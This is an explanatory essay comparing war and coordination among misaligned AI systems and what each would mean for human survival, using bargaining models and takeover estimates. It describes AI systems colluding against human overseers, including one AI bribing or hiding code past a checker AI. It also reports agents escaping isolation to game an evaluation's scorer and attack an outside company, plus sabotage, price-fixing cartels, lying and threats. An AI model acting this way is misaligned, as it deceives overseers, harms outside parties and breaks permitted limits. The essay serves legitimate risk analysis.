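# Would war among misaligned AI systems be worse for humanity than their coordination?

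## What is being compared, and how would we tell which is worse?

Researchers who study catastrophic AI risks worry about systems that pursue goals their makers never intended and grow powerful enough to act on them. Much of this work is about one such system facing humanity. But several could exist at once, built by different companies or states, and they would have to deal with each other as well as people. They might fight, or they might agree on who gets what. Humans would have a lot at stake in the outcome, and possibly little say in it.

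Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks war is the greater danger. An AI system may need to industrialize very fast or seize what humans own to win a war against a peer. He has called this the most likely reason for humanity to die after AI systems take over.

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein lean the other way in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. They tentatively judge that a future with several superintelligent systems is safer for humanity than one with a single system, because people are less likely to lose all influence when power is split. Humans might still have some influence as members of a coalition, much as small states do in international politics.

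These views are only partly opposed, because they address different comparisons. Christiano compares conflict with no conflict and asks who dies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare different numbers of powers and ask mainly who loses control. They also grant that long, fruitless fighting could make humanity a "civilian casualty", and that their case gets stronger as lasting conflict gets less likely. Someone could hold both views and conclude that several powers at peace would be best for people.

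### Terms

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. This definition doesn't specify how much the AI cares about people. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI with zero concern for human welfare. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* allows for systems that would seize power and still care slightly whether humans live. The difference matters a good deal here because war could make an AI abandon its concern for humans only if it had some to begin with.

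An AI faction is one AI system, or a group of copies or allies, that acts as a single party in a conflict or negotiation. A thousand copies of one model that work together are one faction, but they become two if they split into two sides and fight.

Takeover means that misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power. Redwood Research does not count power that AI systems acquire by paying humans for it and largely keeping their side of the deal. Takeover does not require a single winner, because several factions can hold all the power between them. It also need not come before the AI systems turn on each other. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a case in which one of two misaligned systems confronts humans early to gain an advantage over the other. The attack on humans is then already part of the AI war, and any division of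 the deaths between the takeover and the war would be arbitrary.

Coordination is any arrangement, from a treaty to a merger, by which AI factions divide what they want without fighting. It can be partial, as when two factions respect a border but still compete over everything else, including the people on either side of it. Factions that coordinate closely enough to deal with humans as one party form an AI bloc.

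An outcome is unipolar if one AI system holds decisive power and multipolar if several do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "multipolar" for any future that several superintelligences shape through "cooperative or adversarial interactions", so the term covers both a treaty and a hundred years of war.

### Five outcomes

The bare choice between war and coordination hides at least five different endings.

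A war may end with one faction destroying or subduing the rest. It may also wreck so many data centers, factories and power grids that no faction has enough left to rule. Stable deterrence is a lasting standoff in which no faction attacks because each expects to lose more than it would gain. In a negotiated division, the factions agree on shares (of territory, computing power, perhaps distant star systems) and remain separate, with their own goals. In a full merger, they become one, for instance by building a joint successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals.

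Grouping these outcomes by how many powers remain gives a different result from grouping them by whether there was a war. A war with a victor and a full merger both leave one power, while deterrence and division leave several. So Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's reasons for wanting several powers seem to count against a peaceful merger about as much as against a conquest. Christiano's worry about war does not apply to the merger, so the two views conflict over it.

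Deterrence is hard to classify as either war or coordination, because the factions aren't fighting but may still be racing. Redwood Research lists an industrial race among AI systems that cannot coordinate as one way their slight concern for humans could fail to protect us. An AI in such a race may not spare people if doing so would take a substantial part of its resources. Such a standoff could carry much of the danger that Christiano attributes to war.

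Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also offer a small model of when a first strike leaves one power standing. Let *A* be the time the leading AI needs to plan and carry out an attack, *D* the time its rival needs to prepare a defense, and *L* the rival's lag behind the leader. The attack lands before the defense is ready, and one power remains, whenever

*A* < *L* + *D*.

The defender has to make up for its lag as well as match the attacker's speed. In one of their examples, the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defense 3, and a single power is almost certain to emerge. In another, the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defense 3, and the chance of a single power falls to about 0.3 percent. They argue provisionally that defense may well take longer than attack, and that the lag may also be longer than the attack. Either condition is enough to produce a single power, so the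 outcome they think is safer may not be the default.

However, the model allows only two outcomes for an attack. By definition, an attack permanently disempowers any target without a defense and fails against any target that has one in time. The model therefore excludes wars that ruin both sides and offers of terms before a strike. It can distinguish conquest from a world of several powers, but it can't be used to predict what that world would be like.

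### Three measures

How bad an outcome is depends on what we measure. The obvious measure is the chance of extinction, but that needs a definition. Redwood Research counts only the death of every human, caused by an AI takeover and within 300 years of it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a broader term, omnicide, for events that kill all or almost all humans. A war that left a hundred thousand people alive would count as omnicide but not extinction, and the survivors' descendants might rebuild.

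The expected share of people killed can be much larger than the probability of extinction. Redwood Research guesses that, if misaligned AI systems take over, extinction is about 25 percent likely and about 50 percent of people die in expectation. Everyone dies in a quarter of cases, and about 35 percent die on average in the other three quarters, which adds about 26 percentage points to the expected share.

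In its notes, Redwood Research guesses that AI-run industry that ruins the human habitat as a side effect accounts for a 15 percent chance of extinction and about 30 percent of people dead. For worlds where industry has not already killed everyone, it guesses that the killing involved in seizing and holding power accounts for 25 percent of people dead but only a 5 percent chance of extinction. On these guesses, violence kills nearly as many people as industry does but leaves survivors far more often. Redwood Research describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so the figures are weak as forecasts. The pattern seems easier to believe than the numbers, since a faction can kill many people to win without having any reason to kill the survivors.

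Outcomes can also be compared by the chance of recovery, meaning the chance that humans regain control of their future after a takeover or an AI war. Recovery needs survivors, so its probability can't exceed the probability of avoiding extinction, but it can be far lower. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the means to build decent lives (food, shelter, social ties); and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over how civilization develops. A comfortable, well-fed population in a reserve run by AI systems would not be incapacitated, but it would still be disenfranchised, and its chance of recovery might be close to zero even if nobody had died.

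The table shows how the measures can pull apart. Its numbers are invented and forecast nothing.

| Outcome | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| War with one victor | 30% | 60% | 2% |
| War that exhausts all sides | 20% | 75% | 25% |
| Stable deterrence | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Negotiated division | 8% | 15% | 4% |
| Full merger | 5% | 10% | 1% |

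With these numbers, the exhausting war kills the most people but gives humanity its best chance of recovery. The merger is the safest outcome for people now alive but leaves the lowest chance of recovery. Readers who accept every number in the table could therefore still disagree about which outcome is worst. Someone who cares mostly about people now alive would prefer the merger, while someone who cares mostly about the long run might prefer the war, even though it kills three quarters of humanity.

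The rankings also depend heavily on assumptions. The merger's 5 percent chance of extinction assumes that the merged AI has some reason to keep people alive. Redwood Research expects that AI systems with effectively all the power would end up killing everyone if neither their own preferences nor outside incentives gave them such a reason. If the chance of extinction were 95 percent instead, the merger would rank worst on every measure.

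The time horizon also matters, most of all for deterrence. Suppose a standoff has a one percent chance of collapsing into war each year. The chance of collapse is just under 10 percent over ten years, 63 percent over a century, and 95 percent over the 300 years that Redwood Research allows for extinction. The same standoff could therefore rank among the best outcomes after a decade and among the worst after three centuries.

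### What stays fixed

The comparison assumes that the AI systems are already misaligned and too powerful for any human government to stop or punish. Unless stated otherwise, it also assumes that they can run their economy without people. How likely this situation is and how to prevent it are separate questions, though preventing it would be better than any outcome in the table. The probability of war is also a separate question, because an outcome can be both terrible and unlikely.

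The answer changes a lot if some systems might be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI system has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. A system that rules alone then has a one in ten chance of being aligned, whereas if many systems share power, roughly a tenth of them will be. The chance of having at least one aligned system among *n* is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 65 percent for ten systems and above 99 percent for fifty. This is a strong reason to want many powers, but it does not apply if all of them are misaligned. In that case, the argument rests only on the hope that humans could gain leverage among rivals that do not share their values.

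Even in the mixed world, having more systems makes it more likely that some are hostile as well as that some are friendly. With ten systems at those odds, at least one is almost certain to be misaligned. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* conjectures, without a proof for the case of many parties, that a single AI that would do at least as well by confronting humans is enough to make some conflict unavoidable in equilibrium. Bales mentions a more hopeful possibility, in which the systems that respect human flourishing build institutions that restrain the others. It is hard to say in general whether one friendly system protects people more than one hostile system endangers them. But friendly systems would change what both war and settlement mean for humanity, because some factions might fight on its behalf or represent it in negotiations.

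The answer would also change if the AI systems depended on human labor. Thompson, an economist, models AI systems that care nothing for people but want something people produce, such as zinc. When these systems compete, the people who make the zinc can move away from the greediest ones, which limits how much each system takes. When the systems collude, people have nowhere to go and fare worse, though a patient AI would still leave them enough to keep working. In this model, coordination is worse for humans, but they can survive either outcome. These conclusions depend on the AI systems continuing to want human output.

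Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which that condition stops holding. Two allied AI systems win a global war with the help of human supporters and then rule together. They give the survivors pleasant, entertaining lives while privately building a robot workforce that can sustain an economy by itself. When it is ready, they harvest the biosphere, including humans, for building materials and fuel. The two systems remain allied and indifferent to people throughout the story, and the only change is that they no longer need human workers.

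## Why would capable AI systems fight when they could settle?

War destroys part of what the winner hoped to win. If two AI factions can both foresee roughly how a war would end, they would do better to agree on something close to that result without fighting. This incentive might lead very capable systems to always settle, in which case humans would only ever face AI systems that had already come to terms. Human states have the same incentive, though, and they still go to war. Political scientists have studied why for decades, and much of what they found doesn't depend on the fighters being human.

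### The bargaining range

The standard model comes from the political scientist James Fearon. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats war as a lottery that costs money to enter. Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A takes the whole prize with probability *p* and B takes it otherwise. Fighting costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, whoever wins. On average, A gets *p* − *a* from war and B gets 1 − *p* − *b*. A peaceful split that gives A the share *x* is better for both sides whenever

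*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

Suppose A would win a war against B with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 of the total value at stake by fighting. A then expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. War would destroy the remaining 0.2, so both sides prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. This interval is the bargaining range. It exists even if one side is stronger. The stronger side gets a larger share of the settlement, so strength alone gives it no reason to fight.

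Fearon measures the costs of war against what each side stands to gain, so even a very destructive war could count as a small cost to AI systems whose ambitions reach far beyond Earth. Suppose a war that wrecked half the world's data centers would cost each side only a thousandth of what it hoped to gain in the long run. The bargaining range would then run from 0.599 to 0.601. A deal would still exist, but a small error in judging their relative strength could make the factions miss it.

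Fearon also assumes that neither side likes to gamble. A taste for risk can eliminate the range of settlements both sides would accept. Suppose each side values a share *x* of the prize at only *x*², so half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. With the same odds and costs as before, A would need about 71 percent of the prize to give up the war and B would need about 55 percent, which adds up to more than the whole prize. Fearon compares a leader with such preferences to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have held power. A misaligned AI's taste for risk is much harder to guess.

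The costs *a* and *b* are the factions' own losses. Suppose the war would also kill half of humanity. If neither faction cares about people or needs their work, neither cost changes, and the factions are just as willing to risk a fight. Fearon mentions wars in which leaders collect the benefits while soldiers and citizens pay, but he sets them aside to study states that act as units. Humans caught between AI factions would be in the position of those citizens. A settlement wouldn't necessarily treat them better, since the prize A and B divide may include everything humans own.

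### Why a deal might fail

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, extends Fearon's work to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. He lists the ways agents that maximize expected utility can reach an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative, and thinks the list is complete apart from some implausible edge cases. The main causes are private information, an inability to commit to peace, and commitments that turn out to be incompatible. He treats preferences such as spite separately, because a sufficiently spiteful agent may not see conflict as a loss at all.

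**Private information.** Suppose A doesn't know how strong B is. A thinks there is a 0.8 probability that B is weak, in which case A would win a war with probability 0.6, and a 0.2 probability that B is strong, in which case A would win with probability only 0.3. War again costs each side 0.1. A weak B would let A have up to 0.7 of the prize, while a strong B would let it have only 0.4. If A asks for 0.4, it gets 0.4 for certain. If it asks for 0.7, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, so A gets 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6 on average. So A asks for 0.7 and accepts a one-in-five risk of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would announce the same thing.

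Clifton suggests that AI systems might be able to prove their strength by letting rivals inspect copies of them. A strong B would then have good reason to offer such proof, so A could treat silence as a sign of weakness. This stops working if the proof would also reveal something like the design of a secret weapon or a weak point in B's defenses. To avoid that, Clifton suggests that copies of both sides could inspect each other and send back only the information the bargain requires.

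But someone has to check that the copy is genuine. Clifton also worries that a very complex system's willingness to fight may be impossible to describe briefly, so that a rival could learn it only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power. And AI factions would have no earlier AI wars to learn from. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to war between AI systems and people, and expects the two sides to disagree about their chances because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the weapons would be new. Both reasons also seem to apply between AI factions, at least until they become much better at measuring each other. If A and B each put their own chance of winning at 0.7, each will want more than 0.6 of the prize, and no split can satisfy both.

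**Commitment problems.** A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them could later profit by breaking it. In the original example, A would win with probability 0.6. Suppose A is building data centers that will raise its chance to 0.9 before the two sides agree on a split. A will then expect 0.8 from war, so it will leave B at most 0.2 in any settlement. B expects 0.3 from fighting now, so it attacks. A would rather prevent the attack by promising B 0.35, because it would keep 0.65 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war. However, B has no reason to believe the promise, because A could take back most of the 0.35 once it was stronger.

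In this simple version, B attacks whenever A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than the combined damage war would do to both sides, measured as a share of the prize. Here the rise is 0.3 and the combined damage is 0.2. If war did each side damage worth only a thousandth of the prize, a rise from 0.6 to 0.603 would be enough. So enormous stakes both narrow the range of acceptable deals and make small shifts in power dangerous.

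Goldstein expects AI systems to cause large shifts in power, because their abilities can jump as developers add data and computing power, and because they may learn to improve themselves. He worries that humans and AI systems could not make a bargain that lasts through such growth. Two growing AI factions would have the same problem, and they may not know which will be ahead next year.

States have tried to solve commitment problems with treaties, hostages and inspectors. AI systems might do better by building a joint successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty. If both sides handed it their weapons, neither could go back on the deal. Clifton also mentions more modest promises that would help if they were credible. For example, the growing side could promise to limit its growth or compensate the other.

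Some disputes look hard to settle because the prize can't be divided, like a throne or a holy site. The two sides could draw lots. Fearon reports that mafia families have done this for construction contracts. But the loser can still decide to fight, so Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are a kind of commitment problem and don't provide a separate explanation for war.

Being good at making commitments can itself lead AI systems to fight, if their commitments are incompatible. Suppose A binds itself to accept no less than 0.65 of the prize, and B binds itself to accept no less than 0.4. Each demand is within the bargaining range, but together they add up to 1.05, which is more than the whole prize. The two sides then fight, even though they agree about who would win.

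Committing first to a binding demand gives an AI an advantage, because a rival that learns of the demand in time has to adapt to it. Clifton points out that honesty and credibility can't fully prevent clashing demands, because agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. He suggests layers of conditional commitments, in which both sides move to a backup bargaining procedure if their initial demands clash, and to another if that also fails. A different proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it responds to a threat against something unimportant just as it would to a threat against what it really values. If someone then carries out the threat, little of value is lost.

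Perfect commitment could bring peace, but it's unclear whether making AI systems' commitments somewhat more credible would help on balance. Clifton warns that this could encourage the systems to make more threats, some of which they would then carry out, so partial improvements could make war more likely.

**Spite and similar preferences.** Suppose A and B each value a loss to the other as much as an equal gain to themselves. With the original odds and costs, A prefers a settlement to war only if it gets more than 0.6 of the prize, and B only if A gets less than 0.6, so there is no split that both prefer to war. If their spite is half as strong, both prefer a split that gives A between about 0.57 and 0.63, a range one third as wide as the original. Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish a rival forever than accept a settlement other than the one they prefer.

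Clifton thinks that agents that lose nothing by fighting are unlikely, but training could produce milder versions. If developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can do well by hurting the others, even if that lowers its own score. Developers can look for such training environments and remove them, but they have to do this early, because a capable system that already has spiteful goals may have no reason to give them up.

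Clifton's reasons for expecting AI systems to fail at peace are mostly about timing. An AI system may be able to start a devastating war before it can design a trustworthy successor or examine a rival's inner workings. Even if it could make itself more transparent, doing so might take months, and a rival that was building weapons could pull ahead in that time. The danger therefore seems greatest early on, when several systems are growing quickly and none can yet make the guarantees that might keep the peace later.

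The model can help work out which changes would make war more or less likely, but it can't predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a given crisis ended in war is a bit like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### A settlement without humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone on anything like the current path, thinks sufficiently intelligent systems would overcome these obstacles. In *AGI Ruin*, he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He considers it natural and obvious that the 20 would cooperate with each other but not with humans.

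His main reason is that superintelligences could reason about each other's code. An AI that can check how a rival makes decisions doesn't have to take its promises on trust. Humans can't check promises this way, so they can't join agreements that depend on it.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a plan to use one AI to supervise another. Suppose one system designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while another checks the designs for safety and secretly wants paperclips. Without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs, provided the checker can verify the commitment. Alternatively, the designer could hide the code for a new superintelligence in its plans, in a form that the checker would recognize and humans would miss. The new system would then divide the universe between the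 two. In either case, the AIs would be cooperating while the humans believed they were rivals.

The argument combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that superintelligences can make binding deals with each other. Yudkowsky says only that sufficiently intelligent agents can "probably" act as one, and Clifton's doubts about verification apply here. Even if an AI could read a rival's code, the rival may have hidden another copy of itself or a stock of weapons elsewhere.

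The other claim is that humans would have no place in the deal. Their inability to read code is one reason to expect this, but their weakness may matter more. In the bargaining model, a party can hold out for at least what it expects to gain from war. Suppose humans have a 1 percent chance of defeating an AI bloc, and would lose the equivalent of 2 percent of the prize by trying. Their expected gain from war is negative, so they would do better not to fight even if the bloc offered them nothing. This would be true even if they could read every line of the bloc's code. Goldstein limits his own analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power for a similar reason, noting that strategic models don't apply to people who step on anthills.

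States can't read each other's minds, but they have still made many lasting bargains, usually because each side could hurt the other or had something the other wanted. While humans still control power plants, chip factories and armies, AI factions might have to deal with them whether or not humans can verify anything. Yudkowsky's conclusion is therefore most convincing for a world in which humans have already lost most of their power. Before then, it depends on whether humans can use their leverage. A commenter on *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* compares humans to the leader of a developing country who tries to play off two industrial nations that understand each other much better than he understands either.

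AI systems might also find it easier to agree on limits to fighting with each other than with humans. Goldstein says that such limits depend on focal points, features that both sides share and expect each other to respect, as when two armies both have cities to protect. He fears that humans and AI systems will lack them, since an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory. But two AI factions might both depend on data centers and could agree to leave them alone. That agreement would not protect cities, so people could face an almost unlimited war even if the AI systems kept to it.

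### What present agents do

The first evidence of how AI agents treat each other in practice comes from systems far weaker than the ones in these arguments. Some of these systems have fought each other, some have colluded, and a few have done both within hours.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than steal the answers. Some agents risked failing their own task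 by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others.

The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. A small share of the agents' communication was also missing from their data. But the general finding that agents cooperated on a large scale, without permission and to the detriment of an outside company, doesn't depend on exact counts.

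It is less clear what we can infer from this about rivals. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that one internal OpenAI model was behind most of the attack, and that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. So the agents were mostly copies of one model, in effect a single faction. They also had little to fight over, because an agent that found a way to fool the scorer lost nothing by sharing it.

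Training may also explain part of the cooperation. Anderson (2026) writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI blames its practice of training agents to work under other agents' direction, which may have made them too ready to go along with the group. We can't tell from the incident whether agents with that habit would also defer to a rival's agents or only to those that look like colleagues.

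An experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, comes closer to a conflict between factions. The researchers gave three copies of the same model a shared piece of software and told each to translate it into a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Since the software could end up in only one language, at most one agent could complete its task. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

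All of the models quickly concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and began to sabotage the others while protecting their own work. They locked rivals out of their accounts, shut down their programs and disguised hostile code as someone else's. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never resolved, but 98 percent of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

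The bargaining model explains much of this fairly well. The agents had private information, since each knew only its own instructions, and they mistook conflicting instructions for hostility. Many of the fights ended when agents learned what the others were trying to do. They apologized, cleaned up their hostile code and asked a human to step in. Their request for human help is some evidence against the idea that AI systems naturally leave people out of their settlements, although these agents had been trained to serve people and had little reason to hide the dispute.

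In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents peacefully awarded a prize they couldn't share by holding a contest to see which programming language performed best. This is close to Fearon's lottery, and here the losers honored the result. But the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral while favoring its own side, and it took care that the others didn't notice. When the losers conceded, they also gave up the jobs their users had assigned them.

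The 98 percent figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some runs one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force more quickly. A lockout is easy to reverse, unlike any human deaths that fighting between AI systems might cause.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold goods in a simulated market. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. When they could talk privately, they started colluding almost immediately. By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices, at the expense of customers, who had no part in the agreement. One agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", which is the same reasoning Fearon applies to war. Even without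 direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Copies of one model don't always cooperate. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, they settled on the same strategy, then all betrayed each other at the same moment and ruined their joint score. In a test with a shared job queue and no way to coordinate, the agents in one run submitted 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Similar minds tend to make the same choice at the same time, which can help them reach a truce but can also lead them to attack each other at once.

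Training can also push the same model toward both cartels and threats. Anderson describes Claude's behavior in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing businesses. After Anthropic added training meant to make the model more resistant to hostile agents, along with some business-specific training, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. These behaviors disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. It is risky to read any of these results as the natural behavior of AI agents, since a change in training reversed one of them.

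More capable systems might be able to verify each other's commitments, which would make settling easier. The agents in Anthropic's software experiment had only messages and good faith to rely on. But those agents were also copies of one model, and giving up meant only failing an assignment. Factions built by different companies, with goals they actually care about and a real chance of destruction if they trust the wrong rival, would find it much harder to settle. The experiments are probably most informative about the early period that worries Clifton, when AI systems can already do serious damage to each other but can't yet prove that they will stop.

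## What would it cost an AI in full control to leave humans alive?

To judge what war or a settlement between AI systems would do to people, we need to know what an AI without rivals would do to them. Suppose one misaligned AI has already won. No army or competing AI threatens it, and it can run its economy without human workers. Whether people live then depends partly on how much of its goals the AI would have to give up to keep them alive, and partly on whether it cares enough to accept that loss.

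In *But why would the AI kill us*, Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher and longtime colleague of Yudkowsky, considers the simplest case, an AI that does not care about people at all. He argues that it would kill us as a by-product of using the Earth, even if it had no wish to hurt us. It could burn plants and animals for energy. It might also build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, which would freeze the Earth. The AI would harvest living things as well as the Sun, so long as it got more energy out than it put in.

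Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them might be easier than watching them forever. Being useful wouldn't protect them for long, because a capable enough AI could rearrange the matter in their bodies into something more useful. He points out that horse numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived, and that the remaining horses survive because some people like them.

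Redwood Research agrees about a completely indifferent AI. The dispute is over how likely such indifference is and how little concern for humans would change the outcome.

### The price

Christiano replied to Soares that an AI would gain very little by killing everyone, and guessed the gain at between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Most of that gain would come from industrializing faster. An AI that industrialized as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat, and Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year.

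The AI would lose little by waiting a month, because its resources would mostly lie in other galaxies, and the expansion of the universe carries those out of reach only slowly. Suppose that the AI loses one five-billionth of everything it could ever reach for each year it waits. It would then lose one part in 60 billion by waiting a month, and one part in a billion by waiting five years.

The energy in living things matters even less. Soares recalls, from an old calculation he hasn't rechecked, that burning a square meter of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. On these figures, all life on Earth contains less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second.

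Soares's worry about a second superintelligence also looks weak once an AI has full control. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us* notes that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that this would take few resources compared with feeding everyone.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky estimates that an AI with a Dyson sphere would have to give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's energy to leave a hole for sunlight to reach the Earth. This fraction falls within Christiano's range, although Yudkowsky expects the AI to refuse.

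How much an AI would lose by sparing humans depends on how patient it is. If it valued everything 5 percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.4 percent of what it wants, which is millions of times more than a billionth. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes on fatalities for Redwood Research, counts impatience as one way a slight concern for humans could fail to protect them. But he thinks impatient systems are less likely to take over, because much of what they wanted would have lost its value by the time they won. They would also be more inclined to accept a deal from humans.

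### Shelters or a living Earth

"Leaving humans alive" can mean several things, and some would take more of the AI's time or resources than others. Greenblatt imagines an AI that builds at full speed until it has enough industry to make shelters, pauses to move everyone inside, and then boils the oceans. He thinks this would delay the AI by less than a year and probably by less than a month.

Keeping the Earth habitable outdoors would take more resources, because the AI would have to build more in space. Greenblatt estimates that this would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one, which would still take only around a billionth of its resources. A commenter was less sure, because starting from the Moon and Mercury would involve delays that are hard to avoid. The option that takes the fewest resources may be to scan people's brains and run them as software, which Greenblatt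 thinks could take about a trillionth.

An AI that left humans alive would make nearly all of the sacrifice at the start. Greenblatt estimates that once it had spread to other stars, it could give humans a whole star using far less than 10⁻²⁰ of its resources. The danger is that the AI would have to show restraint early, when it would lose the most from each month of delay.

An AI with very little concern for people might also preserve them in whatever way takes the fewest resources, for example by scanning them, and some people wouldn't call that survival. Greenblatt counts scanning someone without consent as death unless the person would accept it on reflection. Another commenter suspects that many people, especially religious people who hope for an afterlife, would find being uploaded and traded to aliens more frightening than dying. The AI might also store the scans and never run them,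 which Greenblatt counts as death. Soares says most people he meets would call it death if industry destroyed their bodies and a stored copy of their brain ran later. So some of the disagreement about the chance of extinction is about what counts as being alive.

People in shelters would also be as dependent as people in an AI-run reserve, and they would have even less chance of recovery if the Earth outside was no longer habitable.

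If an AI cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as about humans, it would have to preserve or move whole ecosystems, not just build shelters for eight billion people. One reader of Redwood Research's notes thinks this would make any plan that protects humans look like it needs far more resources.

### Would a tiny preference be enough?

Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to leave humans some sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford it but says no, since a low price doesn't give anyone a reason to pay.

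Christiano thinks an AI could easily have some reason to leave humans alive. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that on the environment, on treating fictional characters well and on honoring gods they doubt exist. He expects AI systems to have messy preferences too, and finds it hard to be confident that none of those preferences would favor the civilization that made the systems. AI systems also learn by imitating people, and their training usually rewards them for being kind, or at least appearing kind.

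The comparison with Arnault is also a bit misleading, because Arnault is refusing to give money away, whereas an AI that destroyed the human habitat would be killing people for a tiny gain. Greenblatt observes that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy.

Soares answers that his essay was only about an AI with no concern for humans at all. He also thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. If he is right, we can't expect a small concern to remain when alignment fails.

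His other main answer is that an AI's tiny concern may be for something other than actual humans. People who set out to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and could end up with something that only resembles nature. An AI might likewise keep an improved imitation of humanity instead of us. In the discussion under another of his essays, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could set them on a path to becoming creatures that understand friendship.

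Christiano replied that most people who want to help a creature would notice if it hated their plan, and would try something else. They might be wrong about what is good for fish in the long run, but they can tell that the fish don't want to be killed. The exchange made Soares think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep the people already alive and warp them in some direction it prefers, rather than kill them.

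A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* argues that if an AI can have a tiny preference for respecting weaker creatures, it could also have a tiny preference for watching its enemies suffer. Christiano accepts this, since he is only arguing against the idea that an AI would be too indifferent to do anything except use our atoms. If killing people gains an AI almost nothing, a tiny preference can be enough to make it spare them or harm them.

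Concern for existing people may not extend to their descendants. Another commenter hates factory farming and wishes chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. An AI that felt this way about humans might let everyone now alive grow old in comfort and then let the species die out.

Another objection is that an AI might care somewhat about actual humans and still give up nothing to keep them alive. A reader of Redwood Research's notes offers the analogy that he values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, so he buys only peaches instead of spending 1 percent of his fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but prefer an extra galaxy to the humans. A galaxy with a hundred billion stars could be just a billionth of its resources.

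We can make this more precise. Let *R* be everything the AI could eventually own, let *c* be the share it loses by sparing humans, and let *v* be the value it places on human survival, measured in the same units as *R*. If its other goals grow in proportion to its resources, it spares humans only when

*v* > *cR*.

The richer the AI expects to be, the more it has to care about humans to spare them. If it instead sets aside a fixed fraction *f* of its resources for humans, it spares them whenever *f* is greater than *c*, the fraction needed to spare them, however rich it becomes.

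Another reader, commenting on Redwood Research's own site, gives an example of the first kind. The AI loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it can use, so killing eight billion people is as bad for it as losing eight million stars. If it can reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, a trillionth of those stars is 100 million. This AI would therefore let everyone die even if keeping them alive meant giving up only that trillionth, which is Christiano's lowest estimate.

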